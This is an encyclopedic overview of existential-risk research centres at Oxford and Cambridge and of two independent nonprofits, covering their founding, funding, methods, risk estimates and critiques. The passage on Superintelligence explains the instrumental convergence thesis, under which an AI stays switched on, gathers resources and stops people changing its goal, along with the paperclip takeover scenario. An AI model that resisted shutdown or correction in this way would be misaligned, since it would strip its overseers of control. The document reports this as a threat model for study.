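# Existential-risk research centers with broad mandates

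## What the centers study and where they came from

Existential-risk research centers study threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple civilization. Most disaster research deals with a single hazard, such as nuclear weapons or infectious disease, but centers with a broad mandate study several catastrophic risks together, including artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. There are few such centers, and the oldest of the main six is the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. Oxford later had the Global Priorities Institute as well, and Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The other two, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Future of Life Institute, are nonprofits that are not part of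 any university.

Scientists worried about human extinction long before there were institutes to study it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field up to 2020, traces much of that concern to the atomic bomb. Veterans of the Manhattan Project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs began in 1957. In the early 1980s, researchers warned of nuclear winter, in which soot from firestorms blocks the sun and harvests fail. Most of this work traced a simple chain of causes from one hazard to catastrophe. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, surveyed many hazards together in a 2003 book and put civilization's chance of surviving the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. But Beard and Torres date the field to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, because it treated all such threats as one class and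 shifted attention from the deaths themselves to the future that humanity would lose.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and severity (endurable or terminal), which gives six categories. For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are global and terminal, and Bostrom defines them as those where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

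The second half of that definition matters because it includes catastrophes that people survive. A collapse from which civilization could never recover would count as existential even if millions of people were still alive. Bostrom's idea of humanity's potential came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. One of his categories, the "crunch", covers any future in which human life continues but never develops into something posthuman. Few people share that ideal, as Beard and Torres point out, and later definitions leave it out. In a 2015 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining existential risk by the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of all possible futures weighted by how likely each one is. In simple terms, an existential risk is a risk of human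 extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Every existential risk is therefore also a global catastrophic risk, but many global catastrophes would not be existential. For example, Bostrom called a world war fought with conventional weapons extremely horrible but classed it as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. The Oxford Martin School's notice for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, lists candidates ranging from natural catastrophes and nuclear war to totalitarianism and social collapse.

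Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has defined global catastrophic risk in much the same way as above, but it limits "existential risk" to outcomes that end in human extinction. Bostrom's definition also includes a collapse without recovery, which the statute would treat as only catastrophic.

Even with an agreed definition, it can be hard to tell whether a hazard is existential. Bostrom counted a risk as existential if, given what people knew at the time, an existential catastrophe had some probability. By that standard the first atomic test was an existential risk, because there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which we now know is physically impossible. All-out nuclear war also qualifies, since nobody can be sure that humanity would survive it. A center that sets out to study only existential risks will probably study many lesser catastrophes too, if only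 to learn how severe they could become.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Two sets of ideas supplied much of the field's motivation, and one of them also supplied people and money. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, took shape in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Ord compared health programs in poor countries in an early paper and found that their cost-effectiveness varied so much that a donor who chose carelessly could lose 99% of the achievable benefit. (Anders Sandberg was a researcher at the institute and wrote its final report.) Effective altruists compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. They started with global poverty, and many later turned to the far future. Beard and Torres estimate that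 a large portion of existential-risk scholars, maybe a significant majority, are effective altruists.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The argument starts from the number of people who could yet live, which the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated to be some 500 trillion if humanity lasts another ten million years on Earth. Anyone who gives their welfare the same weight as that of people alive today has a powerful reason to make sure that they get to live. "Strong" longtermism, which philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute worked out in detail, puts the long-run future first in the most important decisions of the present. Beard and Torres note that most philosophers reject the impersonal ethics behind this kind of argument, and critics hold that we should care about people who exist, not people who might. Those critics can still support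 research on extinction, because every mainstream ethical theory seems to imply that causing extinction would be a profound wrong, though most give that wrong less weight than utilitarians do.

### Why academic money rarely reached the subject

According to Sandberg, academic funders like research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline. The Future of Humanity Institute began with none of these. Bostrom had noticed in 2002 that research on existential risk was neglected, and offered some possible reasons: the gravest risks come from technologies that do not yet exist, the work is unavoidably interdisciplinary and speculative, and people dislike thinking about a depressing topic.

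The lack of a home discipline is a practical obstacle. To judge how likely an engineered virus is to end civilization, a researcher needs some biology, some probability theory and some knowledge of how governments behave, and a grant panel from any one field can assess only part of the result. The lack of a settled method is a deeper problem. Scientists usually estimate how often an accident happens by counting past ones, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Risks can also be calculated from theory, but when the estimated probability of a disaster is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the theory or the arithmetic can be larger than the estimate, a problem that Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand analyzed in 2010. Expert judgment does not settle much either. Beard and Torres think Rees's figure of 50% has little scientific value, although it did draw attention to the subject.

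Researchers adapted by working on what funders would pay for. The Future of Humanity Institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. According to Sandberg, the staff produced what the grant required, and the grant gave them room to pursue the questions they cared about more. The whole field had little funding. In an early survey, Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, listed seven organizations that worked on global catastrophic risks broadly. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had an annual budget of about $1.1 million.

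Some established funders did support the centers. The European Research Council gave the Future of Humanity Institute €2 million for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, agreed to fund a center on the opportunities and challenges of AI for ten years, as Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced that December in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*. Neither grant was for existential risk as such. Established funders seem to have been more willing to pay when applicants presented the work as decision theory or the study of AI.

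### The organizations in late 2026

Both Oxford institutes have closed. The Future of Humanity Institute shut on 16 April 2024 after years of friction with the Faculty of Philosophy, and the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, according to its *History of GPI*.

Both Cambridge centers are still operating. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us*, Rees founded that center in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence are now part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in November 2023 and still lists both among its research centers. The Leverhulme Centre has appointed a new executive director, Rachel Adams. Price writes in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that it opened in October 2016 with a ten-year, £10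 million core grant. On the original schedule, that grant runs out about now. In *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the University of Cambridge invites donations to keep the work going.

Of the two independent organizations, one has shrunk and the other has grown. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, who met at a conference on risk analysis, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. Baum still runs it, but it finished 2024 with its "smallest team ever", according to its *New Website At gcri.org*. The Future of Life Institute began with volunteers and now has more than 20 full-time staff, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking. The job-listing site Built In puts the total at 62 employees, with offices in the United States, Britain and Belgium.

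| Organization | Founded | Place | Legal form | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Oxford | University unit | Closed April 2024 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | United States; director in New York City | Independent nonprofit | Active, very small |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Cambridge | University unit | Active |
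| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | United States, with offices in Britain and Belgium | Independent nonprofit | Active |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Cambridge, with partners in London and Berkeley | University unit | Active, seeking donors |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2018 | Oxford | University unit | Closed July 2025 |

### Six views and four questions

Each organization has a different idea of how to do this work. The Future of Humanity Institute aimed to bring together a few original people from several disciplines, protect them from ordinary academic pressures, and let them search freely for important questions that everyone else had missed. The Global Priorities Institute put prioritization first, reasoning that people who want to do the most good need rigorous philosophy and economics to work out what matters most. The Centre for the Study of Existential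 Risk favors a pluralistic approach, in which researchers with different methods and values study many risks and how they interact. The Leverhulme Centre covers only AI but treats it broadly, studying algorithmic transparency and automated warfare alongside the technology's long-term dangers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a think tank, independent of universities, that tries to connect scholarship with the needs of people in government and industry. The Future of Life Institute has come to rely on public campaigning because it believes governments and companies will not steer dangerous technologies safely unless pressed.

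These views differ on four questions. One is whether a university should host such a center. A university lends a center its reputation and provides colleagues and students, but it also controls hiring and fundraising. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze both at the Future of Humanity Institute starting in 2020.

The centers also differ in how broad their research is. Many effective altruists chose to concentrate on AI because they thought that few people were working on its dangers and that extra effort would go far. Beard and Torres stress that these altruists did not necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. Their argument for concentrating on AI is somewhat weaker now that AI companies and government agencies work on the same problems.

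Conventional grants pulled the Future of Humanity Institute toward topics it considered secondary. Unrestricted funding from private donors, which a center may spend on any part of its mission, removes that pressure but can create another. Beard and Torres suspect that some researchers have kept criticism of effective altruism to themselves for fear of losing funding.

The last disagreement is about how research reaches decision-makers. A center can publish for other scholars, advise officials privately or appeal to the public. Researchers faced this choice before any of the six centers existed. In 1983 Sagan described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a popular magazine, before the scientific paper appeared in *Science*, because he wanted the findings to have more effect on politicians and voters. His decision was controversial among scientists. According to Beard and Torres, Mikhail Gorbachev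 told Ronald Reagan five years later that Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation.

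## Open-ended research: the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for the institute's first three years. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough recounts a story staff told about the gift, in which Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors. Nobody is now sure of the details. Bostrom also made his case to the university's development office.

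Bostrom wanted clever people who knew several disciplines and did not mind working on subjects with no agreed method. One of the first three researchers he hired was Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and a fellow member of the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, was another early recruit, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, joined in 2011. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom and his colleagues thought in very different ways. Bostrom sorted vague ideas into categories, Ord tried to put a number on everything, and Drexler started from a blueprint, as an engineer would.

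### The case for a sheltered institute

Academic funders prefer established subjects, so researchers who take up new ones risk their careers, and important questions can go unstudied even when early progress would be easy. Bostrom responded by paying people to take that risk and protecting them while they did. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. Its researchers found a neglected subject, did enough work to show that progress was possible, attracted other people to it, and moved on once the new field could grow without them.

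Sandberg also gives a more formal reason for spending so much time choosing questions. He believes that in many areas a few options matter far more than all the others, so modest progress on the best question can be worth more than brilliant work on an average one. He thinks it can make sense to spend up to half the difference in value between the best and second-best options on finding out which is better.

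The institute's working rules followed from these ideas. Researchers did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in conventional journals. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted his staff to work "with the smallest possible number of distractions". The institute held very few planning meetings, and most meetings were for discussing ideas. Contracts lasted two or three years, because Oxford made it almost impossible to fire anyone and the institute wanted to take chances on people who might not work out. It offered extensions to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. Sandberg says this selected for people who loved the work. It probably also selected for people who could afford the job insecurity.

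The institute tried to give little weight to credentials, but Oxford often prevented this. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to make a senior appointment in any discipline other than philosophy. Funding also limited the institute's freedom. In the early years, when it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, they spent some of their time on less relevant topics to bring in money.

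Private money later removed much of that pressure, and the institute grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, not counting interns and visitors. Researchers could start their own teams and run them largely as they liked. In 2018 the institute began a two-year program for young researchers, because many applicants for its ordinary jobs seemed too attached to narrow topics. A loose structure that suits four people may not suit 40, and Sandberg thinks the institute "somewhat failed" to replace its early informality with something better.

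It is hard to say how well the institute fostered new fields. Several of its subjects became established fields, but most of the detailed evidence comes from Sandberg, who admits that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. He also says that others were working on many of these subjects early on, and that outside associates sometimes did most of the work to build a field. Some of the fields' growth would presumably have happened without the institute.

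### From human enhancement to digital minds

The institute's first main subject was human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs, genetic selection or other technology to improve people's abilities. In one of its best-known papers on this, Bostrom and Ord proposed a "reversal test", in which people who object to raising some human trait, such as intelligence, are asked whether they would like to lower it instead. If they oppose both changes, they need to explain why the present level is best or admit that they may simply prefer what they are used to.

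By 2010 the institute was winding this work down. The academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and the researchers had come to believe catastrophic risks and AI would matter more. In 2008, the year Bostrom and Ćirković's book on global catastrophic risks came out, the institute had held a conference on the subject, which Sandberg considers a milestone in building an academic community. AI was only one of several topics, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who was among the first to warn about superintelligent machines.

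The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its staff began publishing at mainstream AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted there was any real science in the subject. The staff later concluded that a technical solution would not be enough, since companies and governments would still have to use it. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modeled a race between AI projects and found that when the winner takes everything, competitors may sacrifice safety for speed. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a program on AI governance, which became the institute's largest team before leaving Oxford in 2021.

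A separate team worked on biological risks, especially technologies that could let more people create dangerous pathogens. The institute's abstract work had a practical use here. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas had described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose five scientists each know how to make a virus more dangerous, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one will publish is about 41%, even if all five mean well. The danger grows as more people are able to act. The remedy is for them to decide together or defer to an institution that can make the decision.

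During the pandemic, members of the institute forecast the spread of COVID-19 and contributed to a study of which government restrictions had reduced it. In its last years, the institute started a program on digital minds, led by Robert Long, to consider whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral concern. Long and his co-authors checked whether existing AI systems had the features that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important.

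### How a chapter became *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book about existential risk in general. One chapter was about AI, and it kept growing as he found that controlling a machine smarter than people would be much harder than he had expected. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where the speakers included Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new company DeepMind. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts and wrote papers of its own. The chapter became the whole book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014.

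Two claims are central to its argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a pointless one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it stays switched on, acquires resources and prevents people from changing that goal.

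Bostrom had illustrated the danger earlier with a machine whose task is to make paperclips. If it could improve itself without limit, it might turn the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. People would be in danger because they were in its way, even if the machine did not hate them. Bostrom concluded that we should work out how to control such a system before anyone builds it. In the fable that opens the book, a flock of sparrows looks for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helper, before learning how to tame an owl.

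*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman all praised it. Some researchers at the institute disagreed with some of its assumptions. Drexler argued in 2019 that developers could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of specialized services, without a single agent pursuing its own goals. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, said that the classic scenario does not directly apply to language models, because they are not inherently agents. He expected that people would be able to turn them into powerful agents, and developers have since done so. Ord also pointed out that these models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, so the remaining problem is to make them care about those values.

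*Superintelligence* is probably the best single argument for open-ended research. Bostrom could drop the project he had planned when one part of it turned out to matter more, which would have been difficult under a conventional grant. Yudkowsky had already been writing about AI risk outside academia for years, however, and part of Bostrom's contribution was to give the subject academic standing.

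### How likely is extinction from natural causes?

The institute also tried to measure risks. We know roughly how long our species has survived, and a high natural risk of extinction would make such a long survival very unlikely. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) used this reasoning to calculate an upper limit on the risk from all natural hazards combined, including any that nobody has discovered.

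"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes that humanity faces the same risk of natural extinction, *m*, every year. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − *m*, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − *m*)^200,000. If *m* were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be a little under one in a million, so the risk is almost certainly lower. If *m* were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, which is unlikely but possible. The paper repeats the calculation for two longer periods, because fossils from Morocco suggest that our species is more than 200,000 years old, and the genus *Homo* is older still.

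| Length of survival | Annual risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of surviving | Annual risk that leaves a one-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (conservative age of our species) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years (Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

These figures give the chance of surviving so long if the risk had a certain value, not the chance that the risk has that value. To calculate the second, we would also need to estimate how plausible each level of risk seemed before we looked at the fossils. In practice this makes little difference to the stricter bound, because only someone who was already almost sure the risk was high could still believe so after seeing the fossils.

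A more serious objection is that we could not have observed a short history, because only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can study its own fossils. Our long history therefore might not be evidence about the risk at all. To test for this problem, called observer selection bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled the time it takes a species to become capable of such research. In the simplest of their four models, this happens by chance, with the same probability each year. Even if that probability is extremely low, the one-in-a-million bound rises by a factor of only about 1.2, and the weaker one-in-ten bound less than doubles.

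If extinction usually came quickly, the few species that developed science in time would have done so unusually early. For example, if species typically lasted 1,000 years but needed a million years, on average, to develop science, almost all would die out first, and the rare successes would typically have a history of about 1,000 years. Ours is at least 200,000 years long, so we are probably not one of these rare survivors.

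In two of the other models, science develops in several steps or becomes more likely over time. Both give similar results unless early science is almost impossible. The fourth model has no element of chance, and its bias can be severe. If science always takes exactly 195,000 years, every observer must find that humanity has survived that long, so only the last 5,000 years provide evidence about the risk. The paper considers this model implausible because it requires near certainty that no human population could have developed faster. It notes that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior was widespread in Europe.

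Other evidence fits the bound. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has an extinction risk well below 1 in 14,000 a year. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen about once every 17,000 years, which is close to the bound. But our ancestors survived an especially severe one 74,000 years ago, so most such eruptions probably don't cause extinction.

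The bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, so it does not apply to nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Even a natural disease may be more dangerous now that people travel by air. The bound also covers only extinction, so it is little guide to the risk of a collapse from which civilization could not recover. The paper concludes that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker. For example, it combines John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even with an assumption that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. That would put the risk for 1962 at more than four times the paper's most conservative bound. However, Ord said in 2024 that there was no known scientific pathway from a war with present arsenals to human extinction.

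### When the argument is less reliable than the estimate

Some new technologies have no long track record, so scientists have to calculate their risks from theory. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. At the institute's 2008 conference, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one), according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

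Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which a journal published in 2010, explained why nobody should accept such a number as it stands. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster if the report's argument is sound. To find the actual probability, we also have to consider the possibility that the argument is wrong. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A:

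P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Disaster would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, so we also put P(X|not A) at one in 1,000. The first half of the formula comes to about one in a billion, but the second half is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

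A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a paper is not especially pessimistic. "Probing the Improbable" cites a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher, though physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers.

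An argument can fail because its theory, its model or its arithmetic is wrong. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Arithmetic errors are common even when lives depend on the result. In studies of hospitals, staff got the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time.

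A real safety report had a flaw of this kind. Physicists had estimated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that an earlier American collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Their argument needed about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. They argued partly that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions and have not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Five years after the collider opened, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed that this ignored observer selection, since nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet and survive. The collider had been running on a faulty safety argument, although their corrected estimate of below one in a trillion per year still supported the report's conclusion.

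Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk as raise it. That is true of a moderate estimate, but when the starting figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that we have no more reason to fear dropping the pencil than holding on to it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance they were wrong, the estimate in their example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

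A harder problem is estimating P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this. Their method can show that a tiny probability is unreliable, but it cannot supply a better one. They recommended supporting a safety claim with several independent arguments, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail. Mangano and a colleague had done this for the Geneva collider, arguing that any black holes would evaporate and that, even if they did not, the survival of certain dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. Ord and colleagues praised the approach but still thought that, with the whole world at stake, the collider needed further review by people from outside physics.

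### Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*

Ord brought much of this work together in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk for general readers. It includes a table of his best guesses at the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million |
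| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord explained how he reached these figures in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast episode from the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours. He wanted to keep them separate from the scientific evidence, and said that readers of the book did not have to accept them. But he thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks and call them "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or one in ten.

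The figures for natural hazards have the most support. Astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids near the Earth and plotted their paths, and the long survival of our species limits how high the total natural risk could be. Ord had no such record for engineered pandemics. He reasoned that evolution does not select for viruses that kill everyone, but a person might deliberately design one. His 10% figure for AI combines about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century with a 20% chance that we would then lose control of our future.

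Ord's total already assumes that people will respond to the danger. If humanity mostly went on ignoring these risks, he would put the figure at about one in three.

AI accounts for more than half of the total, so the headline figure depends heavily on those two judgments. Someone who agreed with Ord about the first but put the chance of losing control at 2% would estimate the risk from AI at 1 in 100. Progress since 2020 makes the first judgment look cautious but is weaker evidence about the second. The correction from *Probing the Improbable* does not help much, because it is meant for very small estimates. At one in ten, a mistake in the reasoning could easily push the figure in either direction.

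*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a blog post by a writer using the name MichaelA, questions how precise the figures are. Ord wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low, but MichaelA thinks that for many of them even the order of magnitude is uncertain. He also finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" means only a system that seizes control for its own purposes or also includes one that faithfully obeys a dictator. Even so, he knew of no other set of estimates nearly as comprehensive.

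In 2024 Ord described how the risks had changed. He thought climate change had become less of an existential threat, partly because countries were not following the worst emissions path and partly because scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. The risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. The evidence on pandemics was mixed. Governments had coped badly with COVID-19, but scientists had developed vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten. He was concerned that some of the world's largest companies had joined the AI race.

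### The charge of eugenics and utopianism

In April 2024, the month the institute closed, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who also co-wrote the history of the field with Beard, published the paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and, like it, rank people by their supposed abilities. They also argue that the promise of a technological utopia drives the race to build general AI, while people harmed by today's AI get little attention. They would rather engineers build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes that can be tested properly.

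Parts of the institute's record support this account. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and human enhancement was the institute's first main subject. He and Shulman later studied how far parents could raise intelligence by selecting embryos. His 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought other developments would make this irrelevant. In January 2023 he apologized for a 1996 email to the Extropians in which he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the email and said he did not support eugenics as the term is commonly understood. Critics objected that he had left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups.

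Defenders of enhancement say that parents making their own choices are very different from a state sterilizing people. Gebru and Torres do not think this settles the matter, since private choices can still reflect and reinforce prejudice about which lives are worth having. In 2023 the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh argued that earlier versions of the charge treated people with very different politics as a single conspiracy and overlooked a long left-wing tradition of hope about technology.

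Some of the institute's research does not depend on these beliefs. The bound on natural extinction and the formula for flawed arguments assume nothing about what humanity should become. Ord thinks anyone can see why it would be terrible to destroy everything people value, including every cultural tradition they have tried to protect, and that argument does not require a posthuman future.

The charge is stronger against the idea of humanity's "potential", because people have to decide what counts as losing it. Sandberg writes that the present human condition can change, that it is not "the only or best state of being", and that humanity could develop into something wondrous. Someone who shares that hope may see a safe, contented world that never changes as a catastrophe, while many others would call it a success.

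## Deciding what matters most: the Global Priorities Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute hired original people and let them look for neglected questions. The Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford 13 years after it, concentrated on how to decide which problems deserve money and effort. A donor with $1 million could buy malaria nets, campaign for farm animals or pay for research on pandemics. The best choice depends partly on evidence about what each program achieves and partly on philosophical questions, such as how much weight to give animals or people who do not exist yet.

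Sandberg's argument for taking time to choose research questions also applies to choosing causes. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to spend on one of two causes. One does ten times as much good per dollar, but nobody knows which. If the foundation picks at random, it will do on average 55% of the good it could have done. If it first spends $50 million of the money on research that identifies the better cause, it will do 95%.

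In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt recalls compiling the results of popular aid programs to find out which were best, and discovering that the results varied a lot. She expects the problem to be worse in fields with less evidence. That is a good reason to study how to make decisions under uncertainty, but it also suggests that such research may not produce many definite answers.

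### Writing for philosophers and economists

According to the University of Oxford, the institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, worked closely with the economics department, and started with money from Open Philanthropy and two private donors. The philosopher Hilary Greaves directed it until 2022. *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, 2020) gave the institute's central question as how to use limited resources to do the most good.

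The institute wanted other academics to take up this question, so its staff wrote mostly for mainstream journals. In an interview with Michelle Hutchinson, who had just joined the institute, 80,000 Hours (2017) described the hope that academics would improve effective altruists' ideas and that those ideas would gradually spread through society. Journal referees look for mistakes that sympathetic readers might miss, and a paper in a respected journal makes it easier for a young philosopher or economist to work on the same subject. The institute also ran workshops, summer fellowships and a training program for future economists.

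Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute had less freedom than those at the Future of Humanity Institute but more security. Its 2021 job notice, *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy*, offered a four-year contract and reserved at least half of the researcher's time for specified topics. The institute could advertise this post even though the same faculty had already frozen hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute.

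The Global Priorities Institute lists papers in leading philosophy and economics journals. Its own philosophers published in *Ethics* and *Noûs*, but affiliates wrote all the papers it lists in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, and they might well have written them without the institute. Publication was also slow. The institute's best-known paper first came out as a working paper in 2019 and became a book chapter only in 2025.

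Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, succeeded Greaves. She wanted the institute to do more empirical economics and planned to expand into psychology and AI. Its later work included studies of how people judge human extinction and proposals for AI agents that would not resist being shut down. The philosopher Adam Bales became acting director when Vivalt left.

### The argument for strong longtermism

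In the institute's best-known paper, *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue for putting the far future first, by which they mean everything after roughly the next 100 years. They consider what they see as the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend a charitable budget or which career to choose. They argue that the best options in these decisions are also the best, or nearly the best, for the far future, and that most of these options' benefits come then.

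They first estimate how much good $100 can do in the near future. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. They then look for ways to spend $100 that would do much more good than this in the far future.

The answer depends on how many people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate is 10^14 (100 trillion) future lives, which assumes that humanity lasts a million years with 10 billion people living in each century. Their main estimate is 10^24, because humanity might settle other planets or create conscious digital beings. Even a small chance of such a future greatly raises the expected number of lives. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds at least 10^32.

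A large future is important to present decisions only if the effects of our actions last. Greaves and MacAskill argue that some effects do, because some conditions last for an extremely long time once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, so an action that makes it slightly less likely this century could affect everything that comes later.

Asteroid detection shows how they put these numbers together. They cite an estimate that the remaining chance of an asteroid at least 10 kilometers across hitting the Earth in the next 100 years is 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining large asteroids would therefore reduce the risk of extinction by

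1/150,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 ≈ 3.3 × 10^−12

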